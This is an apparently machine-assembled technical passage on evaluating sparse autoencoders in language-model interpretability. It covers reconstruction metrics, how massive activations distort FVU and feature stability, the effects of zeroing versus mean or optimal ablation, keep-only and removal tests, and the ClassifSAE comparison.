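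Within one type of SAE, KL divergence and the increase in loss usually rise and fall with the squared error. Gao and colleagues found that both followed a power law in the squared error when they held L0 fixed and changed only the width. The relationship is weaker when the errors point in different directions.

*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compares the effects of replacing each activation in GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstruction and with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction produced between 2.2 and 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point, depending on the layer. SAEs make activations slightly too short, but this does not explain the gap, since shortening the original activation by the same amount had almost no effect. For SAEs trained on the output of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

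The post also mentions a less worrying explanation. Activations may occupy only some of the available directions, so much of a random error would fall in directions the model doesn't use. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) supports this. Errors from ordinary SAEs had about the same effect as random errors when the random baseline accounted for the covariance of real activations. End-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's output, behaved quite differently. They tend to have a large squared error but a low KL divergence, so they would rank near the bottom by explained variance and near the top by KL divergence.

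An ordinary SAE can use many features to represent a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which replacing the value along a layer's highest-variance direction with values from other inputs changed the output only at the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for this direction, and an end-to-end SAE used two.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

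In language models, a single direction often holds most of the variance in a layer's activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation on a few tokens. Early layers produce these values, which turn those tokens into attention sinks that draw attention from later layers largely regardless of what the text says. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few huge values can put most of a layer's variance on one direction, the first principal component. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, this component's share of the variance ranged from 70% to 99.9%.

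The effect on FVU follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Split the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ into a part along the dominant direction and a part at right angles to it, which Delisle and Tan call content. The squared lengths add up:

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 = \lVert e_{\text{dir}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{content}} \rVert^2 .$$

The same holds for $x - \mu$. Let $w$ be the dominant direction's share of the total variance, and let $\text{FVU}_{\text{dir}}$ and $\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ be the unexplained fractions of each part taken separately. Dividing the error by the total variance then gives

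$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dir}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w} .$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037. Dividing the total FVU by $1 - w$, which is 0.00112, gives 0.33. The SAE therefore explains 99.96% of the variance overall but leaves 33% of the content unexplained, about 890 times the total FVU. The table gives Delisle and Tan's results for TopK SAEs with 64 active features on six of the models.

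| Model | Variance on dominant direction | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE has the lowest total FVU of the six but the highest content FVU. The Gemma-2-9B SAE, which has the highest total FVU, has the third lowest content FVU. The SAEs are still much better than PCA at reconstructing content. On a separate set of Qwen activations, the SAE left 32% of the content unexplained, while keeping the 64 largest principal components for each token left 47%.

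### Why the most important features differ between seeds

Massive activations also distort rankings of features by importance. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance as the rise in loss when they set it to zero in the reconstruction. They then trained SAEs with other random seeds and looked for the same features there, counting two features as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Four other models gave similar results. The problem is concentrated at the very top of the ranking, and by the top 150 features GPT-2's recurrence rate is back to normal.

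The reason is that an SAE can build the dominant direction in endlessly many ways. One feature pointing along it is enough. But two features that lean slightly towards it also work, provided that their other components cancel. Take an activation $a v$, where $v$ is the dominant direction, and two features

$$d_+ = 0.2\,v + 0.98\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.2\,v - 0.98\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both features fire with value $2.5a$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a v$. A different seed may settle on a different $u$, and its features will then have a cosine of only 0.04 with these. TopK training has no reason to prefer one solution to another, since all of them have zero error.

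Removing $d_+$ leaves $0.5a\,v - 2.45a\,u$, so the squared error is $6.25a^2$, nearly all of it along $u$. Removing both features gives a squared error of only $a^2$, less than a sixth as much. The feature $d_+$ therefore looks very important when removed alone, but most of the error comes from the other feature, which the evaluator left in place.

Delisle and Tan found such groups in all ten models. In each SAE, 38 to 106 features, about 1% of those that ever fired, leaned moderately towards the dominant direction. At most 2.6% of these features recurred across seeds. To test the cancellation, they removed only the part of each top-50 feature at right angles to the dominant direction, which leaves the reconstruction of that direction intact. This reproduced 97.5% of the damage in GPT-2 and 92% in Qwen, but only 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

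An L1 penalty, which TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU training dropped, largely prevents the problem. In the example, the two feature values sum to $5a$, while a single aligned feature would need a value of only $a$, so a penalty on the sum favours the aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and content FVU changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs with the original L1 penalty had recurrence rates of 95% or more in every model tested.

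The value that replaces a deleted feature matters too. Using the feature's average instead of zero did not help. Delisle and Tan left the feature off wherever it was already off and elsewhere replaced its value with one drawn from its other firings. With this procedure, 83% of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so a more realistic replacement value does not reliably solve the problem.

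### Removing the dominant direction before training

Delisle and Tan's own remedy is to handle the dominant direction separately from the SAE. They compute the direction from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on the remainder. At evaluation time, they add the component back to the SAE's reconstruction before passing it to the rest of the model. This step is essential because the model relies on the direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, fixing the component at its average raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

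In the models with the problem, the recurrence rate of the top 50 features rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. In Qwen, content FVU fell by 33.9% and the increase in loss after substitution was 44% smaller. Content FVU improved by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The gains probably come from freed capacity, since an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on the dominant direction for tokens with massive activations. The new SAE has one extra number, the component along that direction, but reducing it to 63 active features to compensate kept 99.4% of the gain in Qwen and 68–80% in three other models.

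An evaluator who cannot retrain the SAE can exclude features aligned with the dominant direction from the importance ranking. This gave recurrence rates of 77.5% to 96%. The remaining top features were also more useful. In a test of whether editing five features could switch Pythia-1.4B between "is" and "are", the success rate rose from 0% to 32%. But neither remedy makes the dictionary as a whole stable. With the dominant direction removed, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, about the same as before.

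The problem does not arise in every model or layer. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for the smallest share of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recurred.

No single simple filter works for every model. Excluding the first token of each text cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which has massive activations at later positions too. Llama's result also depends on a special token that its tokenizer puts at the start of every text. Without that token, the share is still 91% after the first position is excluded. An evaluator therefore has to measure $w$ on the tokens used to compute the score.

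Massive activations affect some publicly released SAEs more than others, mainly because of differences in preprocessing. Content FVU is only 2–5% higher than total FVU in a typical SAE from Google's Gemma Scope, Llama Scope or OpenAI's GPT-2 set, but about twice the total in Gemma Scope 2. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to the same length, which shrinks the massive ones. On the original activations, one of these SAEs has a content FVU almost 11 times its total FVU. Qwen Scope's SAEs were trained without extreme activations and reconstruct them poorly. At an early layer of Qwen3-8B, one of them has a total FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, slightly worse than always guessing the average activation. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations lowers it to 0.24.

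## What zeroing the unselected features does to a reconstruction

The reconstruction scores described so far let every feature of the SAE contribute, but many comparisons concern only a handful of features, such as the 20 most relevant to a classifier's labels. Evaluators often mask the other features by setting them to zero, then decode the selected features at their original values and run the model on the result. Masking removes the unfair advantage the SAE would get from the unselected features, but it can also damage the reconstruction for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the selected ones.

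### Why evaluators mask

Le Bail and colleagues zeroed the unselected features to make the comparison between methods fair. Suppose a rival method describes each sentence with 20 concepts, and the evaluator has selected 20 of the SAE's 1,500 features. If the other 1,480 stay on, the SAE's reconstruction contains information that the rival's does not. The SAE's recovery accuracy would also be the same for any choice of 20, because the reconstruction would not change, so it would measure the whole dictionary instead of the selected features.

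The argument against masking is that it makes an SAE rebuild the activation from 20 features with a decoder that wasn't trained to do so. Training adjusts the SAE's directions and constant term while all the features are available, so each direction only has to represent what the others leave out. By contrast, a method with 20 concepts learns a decoder for exactly those 20. ConceptSHAP, for example, trains a two-layer network to decode its concepts.

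The masked reconstruction may also be unlike any activation the model normally processes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common interventions, including replacing an activation with its full SAE reconstruction, produced activations with a different distribution from natural ones. The difference can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, a displacement $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. But in small networks that the researchers designed, a displacement could also activate a pathway that natural inputs don't, so that the output reflected the intervention more than the model's usual computation.

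There is indirect evidence that the combination of active features matters. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by replacing each active feature with another that fires about as often, keeping the same values. They then moved a real activation towards a target in 100 small steps and recorded the step at which the model's final layer changed fastest. That step averaged 41.1 when the target was another real activation, 49.6 when it was artificial and 52.5 when it was a random point with realistic mean and covariance. Artificial activations that also preserved the angles between the strongest feature and the others averaged 43.5, much closer to the result for real activations. Masking also breaks up natural combinations, but it removes features rather than swapping them.

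### The error that masking adds

The size of the damage follows from a short calculation. Let $S$ be the set of selected features, and let $m$ be the summed contribution of the features that masking sets to zero:

$$m = \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i .$$

The full reconstruction $\hat{x}$ misses the SAE error term $e = x - \hat{x}$. The masked reconstruction $\hat{x}_S = \hat{x} - m$ misses both $e$ and $m$, so its squared error is

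$$\lVert x - \hat{x}_S \rVert^2 = \lVert e + m \rVert^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2 + \lVert m \rVert^2 + 2\, e \cdot m .$$

The first term is the squared error of the full reconstruction, and masking adds the other two. The cross term $2\,e \cdot m$ can be negative on a single input, which reduces the added error, but it should average to roughly zero over the training data. This is because, as in ordinary linear regression, a decoder that minimises the average squared error for given feature values gives $\mathbb{E}[z_i e] = 0$ for every feature, and therefore $\mathbb{E}[e \cdot m] = 0$. Masking then increases the average squared error by $\mathbb{E}\lVert m \rVert^2$. The increase may be larger for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Their features fire too weakly, so their errors tend to point in the same direction as the missing contributions, which makes the cross term positive.

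Masking is harmless when the unselected features are already inactive, since $m$ is then zero. This can happen in a TopK SAE with $k = 10$ if all ten active features are among the 20 selected. But if a token has 80 active features, masking removes at least 60 of them. Masking makes the reconstruction much worse when the unselected features carry much of the activation.

The number of zeroed features is a poor guide to how much the loss rises, partly because of the cancelling features that Delisle and Tan found. Zeroing one of GPT-2's 50 most important features raised the loss by 0.0966 on average. The average fell to 0.0130 for the new top 50 when the ranking excluded the 2.3% of live features that leaned towards the dominant direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the same exclusion lowered the average only from 0.0180 to 0.0152.

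Leaving out inactive features doesn't change the reconstruction, but it can distort other analyses. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied graphs that show how changing a feature at one layer would affect features at the next. Li rewrote the graph of one SAE in terms of the features of another, trained from a different seed. The rewritten graph captured 85% of the original's squared size when it used all of the second SAE's features, but 47% when it used only those active on the input. This loss also splits into the squared size of the removed part and a cross term. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the TopK cutoff recovered 73% of the loss.

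### A worked example

The following example is artificial, with numbers chosen to make the effect easy to see. It gives no indication of how often the effect occurs in real models. The activation is $x = (4.3,\ 2.5)$, and an SAE with zero bias has three features with directions

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad d_3 = (0,\ 1).$$

The code is $(3, 2, 1)$, so the full reconstruction is $3d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3 = (4.2,\ 2.6)$. The error term is $e = (0.1,\ -0.1)$, with a squared length of 0.02.

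The evaluator selects only the first feature and zeroes the other two. The missing contribution is $m = 2d_2 + d_3 = (1.2,\ 2.6)$, and the formula gives

$$0.02 + 8.20 - 0.28 = 7.94 .$$

Suppose instead that the evaluator sets the second and third features to their averages over a dataset, 1.5 and 1.2. The reconstruction becomes $(3.9,\ 2.4)$, with a squared error of 0.17. A classifier then labels each vector A if the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 2, and B otherwise.

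| Input to the classifier | Vector | Squared error | First minus second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (4.3, 2.5) | 0 | 1.8 | B |
| Full reconstruction | (4.2, 2.6) | 0.02 | 1.6 | B |
| Others set to zero | (3, 0) | 7.94 | 3.0 | A |
| Others set to their averages | (3.9, 2.4) | 0.17 | 1.5 | B |

Only zeroing changes the classifier's decision, even though the last two rows contain the same information about this input, namely that the first feature has the value 3. An evaluator who zeroed the other features would conclude that the first feature is not enough to preserve the decision, while one who replaced them with their averages would conclude that it is.

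### Alternatives to zero

The advantage of averages over zeros has a simple formula. Let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m$ over the dataset, and suppose that the SAE's errors average to zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e + m \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert e + m - \bar{m} \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar{m} \rVert^2 ,$$

so zeroing has a higher average squared error than mean ablation by exactly $\lVert \bar{m} \rVert^2$. With every feature at its average, the decoder returns the average activation, which is the trivial predictor that FVU uses as its baseline. With every feature at zero it returns only its constant term, which may be far from any real activation.

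Mean ablation helps less when the unselected features are rare. A feature that fires on 1% of inputs with the value 5 has an average of 0.05. Where it fires, mean ablation still loses 4.95 of the 5. On the other 99% of inputs, mean ablation adds 0.05 of a feature that should be absent. This side effect appears in the experiments of *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). Mean ablation changed the model's output score at tokens where the feature was inactive, but zeroing did not.

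Another option, resampling, gives each unselected feature its value on a different input, chosen at random. The resulting combination of values may not occur naturally, even though each value does. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from one activation and the second from another can give a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside the circle.

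Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which any such replacement can hurt a model. *Deletion* removes information about the input that the model needed. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one, or receives signals that contradict each other. Importance should reflect deletion alone. They therefore replace a component with the constant $a^*$ that does the least harm,

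$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X, a),\, M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's normal output on input $X$, $M(X, a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. A constant tells the model nothing about the particular input, so if another constant does more harm, the excess must come from spoofing.

They compared the choices on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated one attention head or MLP block at a time. The table also includes counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names. This method is the most carefully matched of the older ones, but an evaluator must design suitable pairs of sentences for each task.

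| Replacement value | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched counterfactual input | 88.9% | 1 |
| Loss-minimising constant | 100% | 0.907 |

So for the median component, about 89% of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. The low rank correlation means that zeroing also ranked the components differently. But these components are whole heads and blocks, and the figures may not apply to SAE features, for which zero is a normal value.

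Researchers find the constant by starting from the average and adjusting it with gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, runs up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on held-out data no longer improves. The best constant depends on which components remain, so someone evaluating an SAE would have to refit it for every set of selected features. The constant can also encode facts about the task as a whole, such as which label is most common, so the evaluator also needs to score a baseline in which no features are selected.

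A further alternative is to refit the decoder. The evaluator keeps the values of the selected features and fits a new constant and new directions for them, by least squares on separate training data. This gives the SAE what the smaller rival already had, a decoder built for its own concepts. On the fitting data, its squared error can be no higher than with zeros or averages, because both are special cases of the refitted decoder. But refitting changes the features' directions. If only feature 1 is selected and the SAE's errors are uncorrelated with its value, the new direction is

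$$d_1' = d_1 + \sum_{i \neq 1} \frac{\text{Cov}(z_i, z_1)}{\text{Var}(z_1)}\, d_i .$$

In the worked example, suppose the second feature rises by 0.5 on average when the first rises by 1, and the third is unrelated to both. Refitting then changes the first feature's direction from $(1,\ 0)$ to $(1.3,\ 0.4)$. A good score with the refitted direction would show that the feature's value predicts much of the activation, partly because other features vary with it, but not that the SAE's original direction was right.

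The choice of replacement for the unselected features does not always change a study's conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared neurons with SAE features on verb agreement, and its overall results held under zero ablation. Trying at least two replacements is therefore a reasonable way to check whether the ranking changes.

### Keep-only and removal tests

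Masking is a keep-only test: it measures whether the selected features suffice. A removal test measures whether the model needs them, and requires no replacement for the unselected features. The evaluator starts from the original activation and subtracts only the selected contributions:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i .$$

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this formula, which keeps all other features and the error term, so neither $m$ nor $e$ is missing.

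Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran both kinds of test on Pythia-70M, for a task in which the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They treated each feature and each SAE error term, at several places in the model, as a node, and selected a set of nodes $C$, called a circuit. Their keep-only score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)} ,$$

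where $m(\cdot)$ now stands for average performance on the task. $m(C)$ is the performance with every node outside the circuit set to its average, $m(M)$ that of the intact model, and $m(\emptyset)$ that of a model with every node at its average. Including $m(\emptyset)$ ensures that the circuit gets no credit for what the averages achieve by themselves. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. For the removal test, Marks and colleagues applied the same formula to everything outside the circuit. Ablating only a few feature nodes was enough to eliminate the model's performance, even with all the error terms left in.

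The error terms present the same dilemma as the unselected features. They accounted for 1–15% of the variance in these SAEs, and nobody can interpret them, so a keep-only test that retains them adds information from outside the SAE's dictionary. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) excludes them from its comparison to keep it fair. But when Marks and colleagues dropped the error terms of the residual stream, the main channel that carries activations from layer to layer, the model's performance fell severely. Dropping those of the attention and MLP layers did less harm. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern. A keep-only score without error terms therefore partly measures the SAE's overall reconstruction error, which does not depend on the features the evaluator selected.

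Leaving the error term in place also has a drawback, because the term comes from the original activation and might have been different if the features had been different. Li switched off one feature in Pythia-70M, predicted the resulting feature values at the next layer, and inserted them into the model with the original error term. Of two sets of predicted values, the more accurate set gave the worse forecast of the model's output, with an average error of 0.285 compared with 0.146 for the other. A change in the error term should have offset part of the change in the features, but the experiment held the error term fixed.

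Removal tests need a control, because removing anything from a network tends to damage it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured the accuracy lost by zeroing a circuit, then subtracted the loss from zeroing random components of the same number and type. They also zeroed circuits from other tasks. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, this did about as much damage as zeroing the task's own circuit, so a large drop in accuracy did not show that a circuit was specific to its task. These conclusions also held when they used mean ablation instead of zeroing.

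The two tests can disagree. If two features carry the same information, removing either one alone has no effect, so a removal test makes both look unnecessary. A keep-only test would show that either is enough, but it may give a good set of features a low score because the reconstruction is unnatural. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argue that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. If so, a high keep-only score is fairly trustworthy, while a low one is ambiguous. A removal test can instead make features look too important, because any harm from an unnatural activation counts as evidence that the removed features mattered. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues ran both tests for this kind of reason. When they kept only the circuit and set everything else to its average, the model still performed well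 on their tasks, and when they deleted the circuit, performance was severely impaired.

### How masking can make a feature look more important

Some evaluations combine the two tests by masking the unselected features, then deleting one selected feature from the masked reconstruction and counting how often the classifier's answer changes. Masking can then lower recovery accuracy while raising the apparent effect of each remaining feature. This is an inference from how the calculation works, not an experimental finding.

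In the worked example, deleting the first feature from the full reconstruction changes the vector from $(4.2,\ 2.6)$ to $(1.2,\ 2.6)$, and the classifier answers B both times. After masking, the same deletion changes the vector from $(3,\ 0)$ to $(0,\ 0)$, and the answer switches from A to B. The feature's value and direction are the same in both cases, but masking has removed the features that kept the answer at B, so the answer now depends on the first feature alone. Masking therefore lowers recovery accuracy on this input from 1 to 0 and raises the effect of deletion from 0 to 1.

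Masking can also make a feature's effect look smaller. If masking moves most inputs into a region where the classifier always gives the same answer, deleting another feature will rarely change that answer. The evaluator can avoid both distortions by deleting each feature from the original activation. For a rival method with a nonlinear decoder $g$, the evaluator can decode the concepts with and without concept $j$ and subtract the difference, $g(z) - g(z_{\setminus j})$, from the original activation.

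### Retraining after removal

When removing features leaves the rest of a model with unfamiliar inputs, retraining can repair some of the damage. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier relied heavily on gender and identified the profession correctly for only 61.9% of a balanced set of biographies. They found 67 features behind its decisions and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. Further training on the original, unbalanced biographies raised it to 93.1%, so the removal had probably also disrupted the classifier's use of legitimate cues. The retraining did not bring back the reliance on gender, since the classifier's output predicted gender with close to chance accuracy both before retraining (54.0%) and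 after (52.0%).

A smaller repair is to adjust only the model's output. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues often found that a model's confidence was badly calibrated after they cut it down to a circuit, so they fitted a scale and a shift to its final scores. They were unsure whether this was legitimate in general.

Retraining a classifier on the remaining features shows whether they contain enough information for the task, but not whether the original classifier used them. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the classifier fixed for this reason. It trains a linear action classifier once on all of an SAE's features, then zeroes the features with the largest weights. For a standard SAE, zeroing the top 50 lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random features had almost no effect. For an SAE trained to keep its features steady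 from frame to frame, zeroing just the top ten lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. The classifier evidently depended on those ten features, but others may carry the same information. Retraining the classifier without the ten would show whether they do, because accuracy would recover only if the information were available elsewhere.

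## How much masking changes the results

Le Bail and colleagues zeroed every unselected SAE feature when they compared ClassifSAE with four other methods. They do not report scores with those features left on, so their results do not show how much the zeroing changed the scores. Their published activation rates allow a rough estimate of how many active features it removed. Experiments on feature stability, attribution graphs and ablation values provide indirect evidence about its effects.

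### The ClassifSAE comparison

The comparison covers seven language models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion). The four datasets contain news articles on four topics (AG News), positive and negative film reviews (IMDB), offensive and inoffensive tweets, and tweets with positive, negative or neutral sentiment. Le Bail and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models on each dataset. For the two largest, Mistral and Llama, they kept the weights fixed and trained a few extra input vectors, called a soft prompt. Every method extracted 20 concepts from one activation per sentence, taken near the model's output at the token the model uses to choose a label.

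The SAEs had about 1,500 features for BERT and 8,000 for Llama, twice the number of entries in the activation, and at most 10 could be active on a sentence. ClassifSAE's 20 features were determined during training, because the small classifier trained with it took only those as input. An extra penalty discouraged features from firing on more than 10% of sentences. The plain TopK SAE had no such classifier, so Le Bail and colleagues trained a logistic regression on its features afterwards and used that to pick the 20.

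ICA, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept had only 20 concepts each, so there were no others to zero. HI-Concept also removes random subsets of its 20 concepts during training, so its decoder has processed incomplete codes before the evaluation deletes a concept.

Recovery accuracy tests all 20 concepts together. To measure the influence of a single concept, the evaluator sets it to zero in the reconstruction and checks whether the answer changes. The *global* effect of a concept is the share of all test sentences on which the answer changes. The *conditional* effect is the share among only those sentences where the concept was active. Zeroing an inactive concept changes nothing, so

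$$\text{global effect} = \text{activation rate} \times \text{conditional effect}.$$

A concept that is active on 5% of sentences and changes the answer on 40% of those has a conditional effect of 40% but a global effect of 2%. Le Bail and colleagues report conditional effects to avoid penalising concepts for being sparse. Each table cell shows recovery accuracy followed by the conditional label-flip rate, both in percent and averaged over the four datasets.

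| Model | ICA | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | TopK SAE | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.5 / 2.5 | 96.5 / 6.6 | 99.3 / 29.7 | 97.4 / 2.0 | 97.7 / 9.9 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 99.8 / 2.4 | 98.0 / 0.5 | 99.7 / 33.8 | 98.5 / 3.4 | 98.4 / 14.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 99.3 / 2.9 | 96.0 / 4.0 | 99.4 / 16.8 | 95.5 / 2.0 | 97.0 / 14.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 99.1 / 3.6 | 94.1 / 3.9 | 99.5 / 16.8 | 98.1 / 4.3 | 95.9 / 14.9 |
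| GPT-J | 99.5 / 3.1 | 96.1 / 2.9 | 99.4 / 26.2 | 94.5 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 12.0 |
| Mistral | 96.7 / 3.5 | 93.5 / 3.5 | 99.0 / 16.4 | 91.3 / 11.6 | 95.9 / 11.3 |
| Llama | 93.6 / 3.7 | 89.2 / 2.4 | 98.3 / 7.3 | 88.9 / 16.0 | 96.4 / 17.6 |

HI-Concept has the highest flip rate on every model except Llama, where ClassifSAE has the highest. ClassifSAE has a higher recovery accuracy than the plain SAE on five models and a higher flip rate on six. It also trains much faster than HI-Concept (14 minutes against 84 for Llama on AG News), because its training doesn't run any part of the language model.

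These averages hide large differences between datasets. HI-Concept's flip rate ranges from 0.5% for Llama on film reviews to 81.3% for DeBERTa on news articles. On offensive tweets, ClassifSAE has a higher flip rate than HI-Concept on five of the seven models. All the results come from one random seed, so small gaps, such as the one between the two SAEs on Mistral, may not be repeatable.

Measuring conditional rather than global effects also changes the ranking. Multiplying each method's average flip rate by its average activation rate gives a rough estimate of its global effect. By this estimate, ClassifSAE drops from second place to fourth on BERT and from first to fourth on Llama, because its concepts are active on only about 10% of sentences. The conditional effect is more useful for explaining a particular decision in which a concept appeared, while the global effect is more useful for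 estimating how many decisions depend on that concept.

Deleting concepts one at a time can also understate their influence. On Pythia-1B and AG News, Le Bail and colleagues assigned each concept to the class on which it was most active, then deleted growing shares of each class's concepts. At first, accuracy fell less for the plain SAE than for ClassifSAE, but the drops were about the same once all of a class's concepts were deleted. The plain SAE had apparently spread the same information over several features, so deleting one of them had little effect.

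### How many active features the zeroing removed

The activation rates in the same results roughly indicate how much of each SAE's code remained after the zeroing. On Llama, the plain SAE's 20 selected features were each active on 41.9% of sentences on average, so about 8 were active per sentence, out of at most 10 active features in the whole SAE. ClassifSAE's rate was 10.1%, which gives about 2 out of at most 10. Zeroing therefore removed up to 2 active features per sentence from the plain SAE and up to 8 from ClassifSAE. These are estimates, partly because Le Bail and colleagues discarded selected features that hardly ever fired.

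ClassifSAE still had the higher recovery accuracy, 96.4% compared with 88.9%. Its training had concentrated the information about the label in the 20 selected features, so the other features could matter a lot for reconstructing the activation but have little effect on the classifier's answer.

The plain SAE's worst result shows why the unmasked score is needed. On Llama and tweet sentiment, its recovery accuracy was only 70.5%, although Le Bail and colleagues had tuned the methods to stay above 80%. The selected features had an activation rate of about 45%, so roughly 9 of the 10 active features remained after the zeroing. The SAE itself may be at fault if its full reconstruction was already poor, in which case the unmasked score would also be near 70%. The low accuracy may instead be a consequence of the evaluation if the one missing feature made a large contribution, and the unmasked score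 would then be much higher.

The plain SAE's flip rates fit the earlier argument that masking can make a feature look more important. Its flip rate averaged 14.6% on the five combinations of model and dataset, out of 28, where its recovery accuracy was below 90%, and 2.3% on the seven where its recovery accuracy was at least 99%.

But difficult datasets could produce the same pattern, because a small change to the activation can alter the answer when the classifier is unsure. ICA had no unselected features to zero, but on all seven models its lowest recovery accuracy and highest flip rate still both came from tweet sentiment. So some of the pattern in the plain SAE's scores probably reflects difficulty rather than masking.

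The results may also depend on how the 20 features were selected. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares several ways of choosing up to 10 SAE features for a task, across four language models. One method uses gradients to estimate how much ablating each feature would change the model's output. Another uses a linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activity. On new prompts, ablating the gradient-selected features had a larger average effect than ablating the probe-selected ones for every model and task. The logistic regression that selected the plain SAE's features is also a probe, so it may have missed SAE features with a larger effect on the output.

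### Zeroing stable and unstable features

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested more directly which features matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. They called a feature *stable* if it was present in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and *unstable* if it was present in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

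Gerasimov and colleagues then zeroed random samples of stable and unstable features, leaving all other features on. This is closer to SAEBench's SCR and TPP tests, which also zero a chosen set of features, than to the ClassifSAE evaluation. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team zeroed four times as many unstable features. This barely changed the explained variance and only modestly affected the model's next-token loss. Zeroing the stable features worsened both much more.

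Zeroing features usually shortens the reconstruction as well as changing its direction, and the shortening alone might affect the model. The researchers therefore also ran a version that stretches the masked reconstruction $\hat{x}_S$ back to the length of the full one:

$$\tilde{x}_S = \hat{x}_S \,\frac{\lVert \hat{x} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{x}_S \rVert} .$$

This corrects the reconstruction's length but cannot restore the missing directions. Anyone who suspects that a masked score is low only because the reconstruction is too short could apply the same correction with almost no extra work.

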